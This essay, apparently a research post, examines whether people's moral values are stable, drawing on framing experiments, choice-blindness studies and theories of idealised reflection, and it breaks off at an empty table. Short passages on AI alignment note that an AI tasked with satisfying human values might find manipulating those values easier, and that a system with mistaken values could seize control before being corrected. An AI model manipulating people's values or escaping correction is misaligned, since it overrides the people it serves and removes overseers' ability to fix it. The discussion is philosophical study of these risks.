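Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Of those who read that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it. Of those who read that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, only 22% preferred it.

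*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this sort with 49,564 participants. When different people read each version, their answers differed on average by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). On a question that divides people evenly, that is roughly the difference between 60% giving an answer under one version and 40% giving it under the other. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the journals, and adjusting for their absence lowered the estimate to d = 0.22, or roughly 54% against 46%.

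Even that may be too high for moral questions in general, since 207 of the 243 effect sizes they sorted by scenario came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. Their averages for each group suggest a mean effect of very roughly 0.3 for the remaining 36, before any correction. Some critics also deny that the two descriptions are equivalent, because readers may take the statement that 200 people "will be saved" to mean at least 200.

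In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) leaves out the disease problem because it asks people what they would choose rather than what is right. She includes an experiment about a man who lies to sell a car that is likely to break down. The buyer is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. 88% of participants judged it worse to lie to a friend when they read the stranger version first, compared with 66% when they read the friend version first. She treats the 22-point gap as a 22% chance that the order determined a participant's answer. She calculates that, across the statistically significant effects, an average of 80% of judgments would have been the same in the other frame. She is inclined to think this is reliable enough for a moral intuition to count as justified until someone produces a reason against it.

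McDonald and colleagues object that the gap between groups is not the probability that a frame determined any one person's judgment. They have a point, because people who change in opposite directions cancel out. If 88% of one group and 66% of the other give the same answer, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could have answered differently in the other order. With 60% and 40%, the range is 20% to 100%.

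The two sides disagree less about the size of the effects than their conclusions suggest. A 20-point gap on an evenly divided question corresponds to d = 0.50, the uncorrected figure McDonald and colleagues report. Most of the dispute is over how unreliable a judgment can be and still be justified, and they accept that this depends partly on what is at stake.

For someone judging a single person, how the 20 points are distributed matters more. Everyone's chance of saying yes might shift by 20 points, or the frame might fully determine the answers of a fifth of people and not affect the rest. Demaree-Cotton suspects the answer is somewhere in between. To find out, researchers have to show the same people both frames. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the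 reliability of some moral judgments.

Some influences are weak or absent. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, pooled fifty studies that had tried to make people feel disgusted before or while they judged other people's conduct. The average effect was d = 0.11, and it disappeared once they allowed for unpublished results. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a broader review, also finds the evidence on disgust and cleanliness unconvincing but considers order effects real. It seems that an earlier case can make people judge a later one more strictly but seldom more leniently. Framing does not always matter either. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports no significant difference between framings of a trolley dilemma among 1,040 participants.

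A frame can also change how strongly people hold a judgment without changing the judgment itself. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that counting changed verdicts misses this effect. The wording may influence the person with the dying friend as much on an evening when they only just say yes as on an evening when they say no.

The cases that accompany a question can also change the answer. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. When people judged each act separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they judged the two acts together, they reversed the ranking. Similarly, someone thinking about their own dying friend may reach a different answer if they also think about a colleague who hid a diagnosis from his wife, even though they have learned nothing new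 about the friend.

### Whether such values are underdefined

*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* argues that it is a mistake to ask what the respondents in the reporters survey really valued. It says that some people had a firm commitment to press freedom or to national security, but most had weaker versions of both, and the first question made one of them more prominent. Its author, Stuart Armstrong, compares the search for their real values to asking whether Argentina "really" won the 1986 World Cup, in which Diego Maradona scored a famous goal with his hand. People can agree on what happened without that settling whether Argentina "really" won.

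In a later essay, *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) defines contradictory, underdefined and manipulable values. Values are contradictory when a person has firm opinions that conflict, such as loyalty to family and equal concern for everyone. They are underdefined when the person has no strong opinion and the answer can vary greatly with the phrasing. The two categories overlap, since underdefined values become contradictory as the person's opinions become firmer. Values are manipulable when someone capable could exploit weaknesses in a person's thinking to push the values in a chosen direction. Armstrong writes with artificial intelligence in mind. For a system that had to satisfy human values, changing those values might be easier than satisfying them.

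A commenter on that essay attributes the problem to people's predictions rather than their values. The commenter argues that someone who could experience the results of each choice for a while would have a much more definite preference and be harder to sway. The commenter adds that values look messier than they are because people report a single choice when they should report probabilities.

The first part of the reply fits the case of the dying friend fairly well, because much depends on whether the friend would feel betrayed, relieved or just tired, and a different wording might bring a different reaction to mind. That part is less convincing for trolley dilemmas. People are more willing to divert a runaway trolley when the description mentions saving five workers than when it mentions killing one. They don't have to predict the outcome, since both descriptions make clear that five will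 live and one will die. And no one could try both choices with a dying friend and compare them without being changed by the experience.

The second part is close to the distribution view, but it assumes there is one set of probabilities to report. In the reporters survey, a respondent who answered "yes, with probability 0.4" would also have needed to specify that this applied when the question about communists came first.

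Some evidence supports Armstrong's claim that people are most changeable on matters they have thought little about. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes or are personally involved. She also notes that the order in which people read the cases hardly affects their judgments about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. So a person could be highly suggestible about whether to tell the friend tonight or on Sunday, but not at all about whether to steal from them.

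### Why the first reasons crowd out the rest

In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory to explain why people who own an object usually want more money for it than others would pay. According to the theory, a person sets a value by answering a series of questions from memory, one at a time, such as what is good about having the object and what is good about doing without it. The first question gets the fullest answer, partly because attention is limited and partly because recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the opposing set. The person then bases the value on the reasons they recalled.

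On this account, owners first think of reasons to keep the object, and buyers first think of reasons to keep their money. Johnson and colleagues asked people to list their thoughts as they decided, and owners tended to list the favourable ones earlier. When the researchers told people to list their thoughts in the opposite order, the gap between owners' and buyers' prices shrank or vanished. The second result matters more, because people who already like an object may mention its good points first for that reason alone.

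The person with the dying friend might know five reasons to tell and four to keep quiet. Suppose they recall, on average, 80% of the reasons for whichever side they consider first and half of the reasons for the other. If they start with reasons to tell, they will recall 4 for telling and 2 for silence. If they start with reasons for silence, they will recall 3.2 for silence and 2.5 for telling. The order would then change which side they favour, even though they know the same nine reasons each time. Someone with five reasons to tell and only two for silence would favour telling in either order, which may be why framing has less effect on strong attitudes.

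Query theory complicates Zaller and Feldman's inference that people who consider more reasons give steadier answers. If the reasons people think of first make competing reasons harder to recall, considering five reasons may steady an answer little more than considering two. The evidence comes mainly from studies of prices and consumer choices. Query theory plausibly extends to moral conflicts, but this has not been established.

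### Giving reasons for jam and posters

The person can keep the wording, the chair and the hour the same every evening, but they can't remove the introspection itself. Psychologists have studied the effect of introspection by asking some people to explain their preferences without asking others to.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Some of the students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of about 0.11 with a ranking by expert tasters, compared with about 0.55 for the other students. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analysed their reasons, or who rated every feature of every course, made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

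The students were divided between the two tasks and both groups tasted the same jams, so the analysis seems to have changed the ratings. It didn't necessarily make them worse. Expert opinion is an odd standard for personal taste, since a student who loves a jam that experts dislike has made no mistake and may even have discovered something by thinking about it.

Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which then guide the choice, and that rating many features makes the options look more alike. In Thurstone's formula, the second mechanism reduces the gap between the average impressions. If careful analysis halved honesty's lead over kindness, someone who used to favour honesty 80% of the time would do so only about 66% of the time, so more thought would make their answers differ more often from one evening to another.

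The poster study offers a better standard than expert opinion because it measured how satisfied people were with their choices weeks later. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to keep. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) lists the options as a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a balloon, and two photographs of cats with funny captions. Half of the students first wrote down what they liked or disliked about the posters, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. About 36% of the students who gave reasons took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of those who wrote about their degree. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

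A likely explanation is that it is easier to say what is good about a picture of a funny cat than about a painting of irises. Wilson and colleagues add that a change in attitude does not by itself show that reflection is harmful, since the new attitude might be better informed. The lower satisfaction suggests that the new attitude was not better informed in this case.

The error view explains this well, since it holds that the students had a taste and misread it when they searched for reasons. A defender of the distribution view could reply that people who analyse their reasons draw their answers from a different distribution, but would still have to explain why so many of them later regretted their choice. The construction view also fits, because people who make up an answer from whatever they can put into words will give a different answer when words are harder to find.

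These were small experiments on matters of taste, and later work on deliberation is mixed. Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis reported in 2009 that people who deliberated before rating things such as works of art rated them less consistently. Dijksterhuis had also claimed that people make better complex choices when distracted than when deliberating, but a 2015 replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues, with 399 participants, found no such advantage. Neither project repeated the jam or poster study. Reasons may also be more useful in ethics, where people expect one another to have them, than in choosing a poster, so these experiments are weak evidence that someone deciding what they owe a friend should avoid thinking about why.

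### Defending answers that people never gave

In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with a set of moral statements on a clipboard. As the participants turned the page, slips of paper carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning beside the participants' original ratings. Someone who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm innocent people now appeared to have agreed that it cannot. The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

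Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two. Many argued clearly and sincerely for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Some may have been too polite to complain, though politeness does not easily explain such fluent arguments. Others may have assumed they had misread the statement the first time.

People who are misled about an earlier answer can shift their later answers towards the false one. Johansson (2013) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive, then sometimes used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected. Participants detected at most a third of the swaps. When they later chose between the same faces, they were more likely to pick the one they had first rejected. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found the same effect with political attitudes. People who accepted a false record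 of their opinion moved towards it, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger when the researchers also asked them to argue for the false answer.

This weakens the test of asking people whether they stand by an answer they just gave. The kidney participants who almost never took back a choice had at least made those choices themselves. But if people will also stand by answers they never gave, the fact that they confirm an answer is weak evidence that it reflects a value.

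People could still have moral values despite these results. The participants noticed some of the reversals, and presumably very few of them would have been fooled by a slip of paper that said torturing children is fine. The experiments are stronger evidence about the reasons people give, because someone who can argue convincingly for either answer cannot use the quality of the argument to tell which answer is theirs.

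### Misreported experience or varying experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often badly wrong about their current experience, even when they attend to it carefully. Some people say their mental images are as vivid as sight, and others say they have only sketchy images or none. Yet the two groups do about equally well on tasks that seem to require imagery, such as mentally rotating a shape. Some people report seeing clearly across 30 degrees or more of their visual field, while others report a clear spot only a degree or two wide that jumps around. Schwitzgebel thinks that people's experiences are unlikely to differ as much as their descriptions do, and that many of the descriptions must therefore be wrong.

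Jakob Hohwy, another philosopher, replies that the experiences themselves vary and that people report them accurately. How much detail an image needs depends on its purpose. Painting a picture of your house from memory requires a detailed image, but a rough one is enough for comparing two shapes. People who read "picture your house" on a questionnaire are given no purpose, so they form very different images.

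Their dispute closely parallels the one between the error view and the distribution view, and Hohwy's point about purpose applies here too. The question "What do I value?" does not specify a purpose. Someone who asks it before visiting the friend may be doing something different from someone who asks it while writing in a diary, and each may report the result correctly.

Schwitzgebel answers that most people would take the questionnaire as a test of how vivid an image they can form, so they probably try to do much the same thing. He adds that people disagree about what their imagery is like in general, which a temporary difference in purpose does not explain. Tasks such as mental rotation also provide some outside evidence about imagery. For values, the closest equivalents are what a person does, feels and regrets, which is why the telephone calls in the poster study are so useful.

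Schwitzgebel's argument is about experience, and it applies only partly to values. A person might correctly report that honesty feels more important tonight but be wrong about what they value from month to month, or about what caused the feeling. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people can often observe the contents of their minds, such as feelings, but have little or no access to the processes behind them. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson later conceded that these claims went too far. Even so, introspection may not reveal that the wording of a question changed someone's answer, and the person may sincerely give some other reason.

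Another reply is that the person isn't observing anything. The philosopher Richard Moran argues that people normally settle what they believe by considering the facts, without searching their minds for a belief. In the same way, the person with the dying friend might settle what they value by thinking about the friend, honesty and pain. Their "yes" would then be closer to a decision than to a report, and calling it inaccurate would be a mistake. But a decision can change what the person values, so someone who gives this reply can no longer assume that introspection leaves the value unchanged.

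### What happens to the distribution view

Defenders of the distribution view can accommodate framing by giving the person one distribution for each setting, but they must then concede that the claim that the person says yes 80% of the time is incomplete without the wording, the order and anything else that affects the answer. If the chance of yes is 90% under one wording and 60% under another, a figure of 80% reflects how often each wording comes up as well as what the person cares about. A friend who wanted a yes could make it more likely by using the 90% wording.

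How damaging this is depends on the size of the effect. If changing the wording moves the chance of yes from 82% to 78%, we can still usefully treat the answers as coming from roughly one distribution. A shift like the one from 37% to 73% in the reporters survey is too large to treat that way.

The experiments on reasons cast doubt on a different part of the view, the assumption that draws are independent. Suppose the person starts with eight yes tickets and two no tickets, and each evening puts back the ticket they drew along with one more of the same kind. The extra ticket represents how arguing for an answer makes it come more readily the next time. The chance of a yes on the second evening is then 82% if the first draw was yes and 73% if it was no, instead of 80% either way.

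Introspection would have changed the box by the tenth evening, but this would be very hard to detect. Calculated in advance, the chance of a yes is still 80% on each evening. Every order of eight yeses and two noes is also equally likely, so Birnbaum's method of shuffling the answers would not detect the change.

If the effect is strong, it can also make an unsettled value look stable. Suppose each answer adds ten matching tickets instead of one. All ten answers will then agree about 57% of the time, compared with 11% when the draws are independent. In about 3% of cases the person will say no on all ten evenings, even though the box started with four yes tickets for every no ticket. Anyone who applied the instability argument to ten matching answers would wrongly judge this person's value stable. Such answers are therefore weaker evidence of a stable value than they seem, especially if the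 person argued for each answer as they gave it.

### Running the check

The person can test whether the setting matters by varying it on purpose. They could write two versions of the question that they consider equivalent, perhaps "Would I tell them the truth?" and "Would I end their hope?", and toss a coin each evening to decide which to answer. If they chose the wording by mood, they would not know whether the mood or the wording had changed their answer. Separate coin tosses could decide whether they begin with reasons for telling or reasons for silence, and whether they think of a similar case first.

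Twenty evenings would reveal only a large effect. If the person said yes on all ten evenings with one wording and on five out of ten with the other, a gap that wide in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Nine yeses against six could easily be luck. To learn how suggestible they are in general, a person would do better to answer many different dilemmas, each in one of two wordings, than to answer the one about the friend for months.

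Comparing answers with and without reasons is harder, because once a person has written out their reasons, their later quick answers may reflect them. Strandberg and colleagues found effects after a week, so waiting a day is not enough. The quick answers should therefore come first, but then any difference could also be due to drift. Using many dilemmas solves this problem too. The person, or preferably a group of people, can answer a random half of them straight away and give reasons before answering the rest, then return to all of them a few weeks later without looking at the earlier answers.

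If the answers differ, the comparison does not show which ones to trust. In the poster study, people who chose without explaining their choice were later more satisfied with it. Someone who told a friend the truth, or didn't, could likewise ask afterwards whether they regret it, though only about the choice they made. They could also compare the two wordings side by side to see whether either leaves something out. "End their hope" omits that the friend might want to plan their last months, and "tell them the truth" omits how the truth will affect them. But seeing the wordings together is another setting, and Sager's participants reversed their ranking of two acts when they saw the acts together.

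## Checking whether longer reflection settles the answer

Someone who adds up a long column of figures three times may get three different totals, but the column still has one correct total, and a slower count would find it. If longer reflection similarly settled the answer for the person with the dying friend, the eight yeses and two noes would be rough first attempts, and their differences would hardly matter.

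The experiments with jams and posters don't show whether longer reflection would settle the answer, because participants spent only a few minutes writing down reasons. Idealised reflection would require full information, enough time and no errors of reasoning. Nobody has ever carried it out, so philosophers have had to argue about where it would lead.

### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described how a person might reach a settled moral view through reflection. They begin with their considered judgments, the ones they make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. They look for principles that would explain these judgments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they revise one or the other, and they repeat this until the principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

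The person with the dying friend might be sure that a doctor shouldn't lie to a patient who asks for the truth, and equally sure that nobody has to describe an operation in detail to a frightened child. Both judgments might be explained by the principle that we owe the truth to people who want it and can use it. The person could then apply it to the friend, even though their direct judgments about the friend vary.

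Rawls's method doesn't need the varying judgments as a starting point. He set aside judgments that people make with hesitation. In a 1951 paper he had been stricter, requiring evidence that competent judges reach the same judgment about similar cases at other times and places. Under this method, differing answers to one question aren't a problem as long as the person has enough firm judgments about other questions.

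But the method doesn't guarantee a single result. Suppose the person finds each of these judgments plausible:

- It is wrong to deceive a friend about something important.
- It is not wrong to keep this truth from this friend.
- Keeping this truth from this friend would deceive them about something important.

The three judgments can't all be true. If the person considers them one at a time and accepts each unless it conflicts with those already accepted, they will always reject the last. Each judgment comes last in two of the six possible orders. The person concludes that they must tell the friend only if they reject the second judgment, while rejecting either of the others leaves silence as an option. All three results are consistent, so consistency alone doesn't determine which judgment to reject.

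A careful person would instead give up whichever judgment they held least firmly, and the order would then stop mattering, provided the same judgment was always the weakest. If they are surest of the first judgment on most evenings and of the second on others, the result will depend on when they reflect.

Rawls asked whether a reflective equilibrium exists and whether it is unique. He suggested that a person's starting judgments or the course of their reflection might affect where they end up, but he declined to speculate further.

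### Defining a person's good by idealised reflection

Some philosophers use idealised reflection to define what is good for a person. Dale Dorsey summarises the usual version as the view that a person's good depends on what they would desire with, for example, full information or full experience, and not on what they desire now.

Richard Brandt developed a version of this in 1979. He asked which of a person's desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. He expected this to weaken desires that rest on false beliefs, on untypical examples or on deprivation in childhood. It might well remove a wish to stay silent that came from the false belief that bad news shortens lives. But concern for honesty and for the friend's peace of mind would presumably both survive, and the person would still have to rank them.

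Peter Railton's best-known example, from 1986, is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. According to Railton, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want in their actual situation. The informed version acts as an adviser because what it would want for itself could be quite different. It wouldn't need a doctor's explanation, for instance, since it would already know everything the doctor does.

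In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith gave a similar account of what people have reason to do. His ideal adviser has all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, and has made its desires more coherent as a whole. Smith claimed that all such advisers would agree about what to do in a given situation. He thought there was some reason to expect this because moral argument tends to produce agreement.

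If Smith is right that different people's reflections would converge, one person's reflections on different occasions should converge too, since a person usually differs less from one evening to another than two people differ from each other. Brandt's and Railton's theories don't require different people to agree, but they do require each person's reflection to lead to one result, or at least to similar results. Otherwise, they leave what is good for that person partly undefined.

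These theories concern a person's good or their reasons, while the person with the dying friend is asking what they value. But we can easily apply the same method to values. By that method, the person values honesty over kindness in this case if a fully informed version of them would put honesty first.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who grounds value in people's own attitudes should idealise those attitudes. Someone who wants to know the time trusts a good observer with a good watch because the time doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and such an observer is more likely to get it right. This justification doesn't work for the theories above, because on these theories there is no independent fact about value for the adviser to get right. One reply is that information helps people respond to the thing itself instead of a false picture of it, such as when someone wants to drink a glass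 of petrol because they think it is gin. That justifies correcting factual mistakes, but it gives less reason to make the adviser calmer, more imaginative or more consistent than the person is. Dorsey thinks critics and defenders have both gone wrong by overlooking the very different roles that idealisation can play in such a theory.

### Whether there is a single informed standpoint

The ideal adviser has to know what different lives are like, and David Sobel argued in 1994 that no one person could know this about every life open to them. A written report isn't enough, because someone who has never had a child may not learn from a description what having one would be like. Living each life in turn wouldn't work either, because some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Someone who has just spent forty years as a banker in Zurich can't experience Amish life the way a person who has never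 considered living any other way does.

Sobel considered letting the adviser forget each life before starting the next, then remember them all at the end. This makes each life authentic, but it doesn't tell the adviser how to compare them. The Amish farmer and the banker whose lives the adviser remembers judged each other's lives by different standards, and the adviser still needs some standard to judge both. Sobel also worried that an adviser with such rich experience might see an ordinary existence much as we would see severe brain damage, and might want the actual person dead.

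Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that personality, as well as memory, prevents the adviser from appreciating every possible life, because doing so would require incompatible traits. A timid person and a reckless one, for example, get different things out of mountaineering, and nobody can be both at once. If the adviser became different enough to overcome this, the actual person could reasonably ask why its opinion should count for them.

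J. David Velleman raised a related problem for Brandt in 1988. The same fact can be vividly represented in many ways, and each may move a person differently. A photograph of the friend weeping at the news and a letter in which the friend thanks them for it could both be accurate. The instruction to "call the facts vividly to mind" doesn't specify which to look at or for how long, so full information doesn't remove the framing problem.

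Sobel's and Rosati's arguments are convincing against an adviser who must compare whole lives, but less so against one who has to answer a single question. The person deciding whether to tell the friend would benefit greatly from knowing what the friend wants, how other patients have felt about such news, and how the months would probably go in each case. They don't need to have been a banker or a mountaineer. The two anticipated futures overlap almost entirely, and a person of ordinary imagination can think about both in one evening.

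The difficulty arises again when someone has to decide which information is relevant. Whether to include the letter and the photograph depends on how much the friend's gratitude and distress matter, which is close to the question the person was trying to answer. So the more modest kind of adviser is possible, but there may be several, depending on which information is counted as relevant.

### Choosing between idealisations

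Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, focuses on this last problem. People can idealise themselves in many ways, and he doubts that anything determines which way is right. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce off tiny machines, for reasons the actual Joe cannot follow. The actual Joe would rather have happy puppies. He would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but some forms of brainwashing would also make him agree with their results, so his agreement alone does not show whether a process gave him insight or damaged him.

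One answer is that full information makes the difference. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this, since a person who knew every fact would have nothing left to learn from the world. But if facts can't settle what to want for its own sake, more facts can't either. Galaxy Joe would know exactly how much the friend would suffer and how much they would gain from the truth, but he would still have to decide how much each mattered.

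Another answer is that people should use whatever process they endorse. But someone torn between honesty and kindness may also be torn about how to resolve such conflicts, trusting a solitary walk on some days and a talk with a friend on others. This answer also lets people's opinions about how to reflect override everything else they care about. If following their favourite method meant giving up a value they cherished, they might reasonably drop the method instead.

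Carlsmith also considers letting the idealised person choose the method, but this is circular. Almost any process could pass this test, because people tend to approve of whatever produced their present values, as a successful brainwasher's victims would. Adding checks doesn't help much. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and other copies examine every step, one can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies or why they stopped when they did.

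These arguments count strongly against the claim that one idealisation has authority over all others, but they don't establish that the idealisations would disagree. Carlsmith allows that many processes might reach much the same conclusions, or at least agree on a good deal. Hardly any remotely plausible version of him would end up devoted to eating bricks or torturing cats. For the person with the dying friend, every sensible process would probably rule out lying to a friend who begs to be told the truth. The processes might disagree only about a friend who hasn't asked.

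Carlsmith concludes that people can't leave the matter to a hypothetical version of themselves, because they have to decide how much authority to give that version. On this account, valuing is partly choosing, which resembles Moran's point that a "yes" can be closer to a decision than to a report. Whether reflection ever settles the question therefore depends partly on whether the person is willing to settle it.

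### Spread and muddle in Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes giving a very powerful AI the goal of acting on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky called this hypothetical want an extrapolated volition, and he needed terms for cases where such idealised reflection gives no single answer.

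Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. We can easily say that Fred would want box B if he knew this, but it is much harder to say what he would want after years of study and many decisions about what sort of person to be. Yudkowsky notes that Fred's different possible futures might give different answers, and that today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

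He uses "spread" for cases where the extrapolated volition is unpredictable, random or too hard to calculate. For example, your volition has spread if you predictably have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, but not if you will predictably want one or predictably not want one. He uses "muddle" for self-contradiction. Your volition is muddled if you would not want the banana once you got it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it. Someone who would regret telling the friend and equally regret staying silent is also muddled, even if they answer yes every evening.

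Yudkowsky's "spread" describes the results of extrapolation, including uncertainty that comes only from the extrapolator's limits. This differs from the variation in answers drawn from an unchanging distribution. The difference doesn't show in the banana example because it extrapolates by only one day. Similarly, if we extrapolate the person with the dying friend to tomorrow evening, they have an 80% chance of saying yes, and both senses of "spread" apply. But if we extrapolate through years of reflection, and every possible course of it ends in yes, Yudkowsky's spread is zero however much the nightly answers vary.

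Conversely, a person could say yes on a hundred evenings in a row and still have a large spread in Yudkowsky's sense, because they have not yet decided whether to become someone who puts truth before comfort. Yudkowsky says one such unsettled decision could affect millions of others. But a wish to be a better person can also reduce spread, he adds. For example, someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if they were nicer, predictably move to Australia.

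The proposal does not assume that reflection converges. The AI is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to leave options open where they don't. It should also heed a warning more readily than an instruction. An 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to let anyone destroy all of it. He called these quantities ad hoc, expected to replace them, and gave no method for calculating an actual person's spread.

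### Reflection that depends on the path

Suppose the person has ten equally weighty reasons, seven for telling the friend and three for silence. Each evening they think of three at random and go with the majority, so they say yes about 82% of the time. If they thought of five, they would say yes about 92% of the time. If they thought of seven or more, they would always say yes, because only three reasons favour silence. The order of the reasons would make no difference.

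In this case, a defender of stable values can fully explain why the answers differ. Each evening of reflection is too short, and a long enough one would always lead to the same answer.

Now suppose each answer changes the person, as in the earlier case where they start with eight yes tickets and two no tickets and every draw adds ten more of the kind drawn. Over many evenings, each new batch matters less and the proportion of yes tickets settles down, but where it settles depends on the early draws. It ends up above half in about 83% of possible histories and below half in about 17%.

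The person would find it very hard to tell these two cases apart by introspection. In both, the answers waver at first and then become steady, and the person probably feels that they have worked it out. Growing steadiness shows only that one course of reflection is settling on an answer. Before calling the early differences harmless, we need to know that other courses would have settled on the same answer.

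Carlsmith offers a more lifelike example. An altruist learns of a novel that contains no false statements or bad arguments but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and would do the same to them. Does thorough reflection include reading it? They consider the novel a hazard now but would consider it a revelation after reading it. Requiring them to read everything doesn't solve the problem, because someone who reads this novel first may read every later book as an egoist.

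In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported experiments suggesting that the order in which professional philosophers see moral scenarios affects their judgments about as much as it affects other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Rawls's method likewise moves from cases to principles, so a chance difference at the start could affect the resulting theory.

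In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order and framing, and they were no smaller among philosophers who said they had already held a stable opinion on the matter. This is good evidence that a little more thought will not remove these effects, but weak evidence about the result of a much longer process, in which people could consider every order and notice that order had been affecting them.

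No experiment on one person can decide between the two cases, because it would have to run that person's reflection twice from the same start. After a year of thinking about the friend, they remember their conclusion and have been changed by reaching it. Forgetting the conclusion would not restore the start, since habits and feelings can outlast memories. The friend will also have changed, or died. Sobel's adviser, who forgets each life before living the next, is in effect an attempt to imagine such a rerun.

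Researchers could randomly assign a few hundred people to read the same arguments in one of two orders over several months, then compare their final views. If the two groups were divided differently at the end, the order must have mattered for some people, though we could not say which ones. If the groups ended up alike, the order could still have changed individual views in ways that cancelled out. One person could also study many separate dilemmas, flipping a coin each time to decide which side's arguments to read first. That would show how much order usually affects their reflection, but they would have to guess whether the case of the dying friend was typical.

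### When a small difference in values ruins the outcome

Two courses of reflection might lead to slightly different values. Value fragility, in the outcome sense mentioned at the start, is the claim that under strong optimisation such a small difference could result in the loss of nearly everything of value.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky supports the claim with examples of minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that wanted to feel it had helped a friend, but didn't care whether it had, might settle for the feeling. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make great discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He says losing just one such value could leave the future worthless, though not every loss would.

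*In Praise of Boredom* ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness highest among the things whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. But Yudkowsky also says there that we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these few things, so he doesn't think every difference in values is a disaster. Elsewhere, as Carlsmith points out, he seems to claim more broadly that the value of a future drops quickly as one introduces small errors into an exact description of happiness.

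The argument for the broader claim is that two sets of values can agree about familiar cases but disagree about extreme ones. Nearly all moral systems approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share a track through the city and then separate. Any line will do for someone riding only a few stops, but someone with the power to ride to the end needs to choose carefully.

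Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, doubts that small errors are generally so harmful. She observes that Yudkowsky's examples involve leaving something out altogether, as people might forget the nostrils when describing a face from memory. A system that learned from many examples would be more likely to get a face slightly wrong all over, and the result would still look like a face. She also notes that the argument seems to depend on a system with mistaken values taking control quickly and permanently, before anyone can correct those values.

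A common reply to Grace is that nobody has defined what makes two sets of values close. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a person can divide one unit of effort between honesty, h, and kindness, k, and judges the result by

V = hᵃ × k¹⁻ᵃ

where a is the weight they give to honesty. Their best division is to put a share a of the effort into honesty. If a is 0.6 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, Monday's best division is worth about 92% as much by Tuesday's standard as Tuesday's own best. If a is 1 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday, Monday's best division leaves nothing for kindness and is worth nothing at all by Tuesday's standard. The weight changes by 0.2 in both cases.

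The result also depends on how the two goods combine. If a person adds them up, so that V = ah + (1 − a)k, then the best plan on Monday is to put everything into whichever good has more weight. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 on Monday and reversed on Tuesday, Monday's plan is worth two-thirds as much on Tuesday as the best plan for that day, but leaving out one good entirely no longer makes a plan worthless. So anyone claiming that value is or isn't fragile in general needs to specify both the kind of difference and how the person's values combine. The calculation also leaves out the main reason for the broader claim, which is that a very powerful optimiser would find options the person hadn't thought of on either day.

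### Treating two evenings as two value systems

Carlsmith distinguishes the claim that values are fragile from the claim that reflection fails to converge. Two people with slightly different feelings and convictions might end up with identical values after reflection, even if any remaining difference would have been disastrous. Or they might end up with different values and each find the other's ideal future perfectly pleasant. The same distinction applies to the person with the dying friend, if we treat an evening when they answer "yes" and an evening when they answer "no" as two starting points.

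| | Small differences ruin the outcome | Small differences cost little |
|---|---|---|
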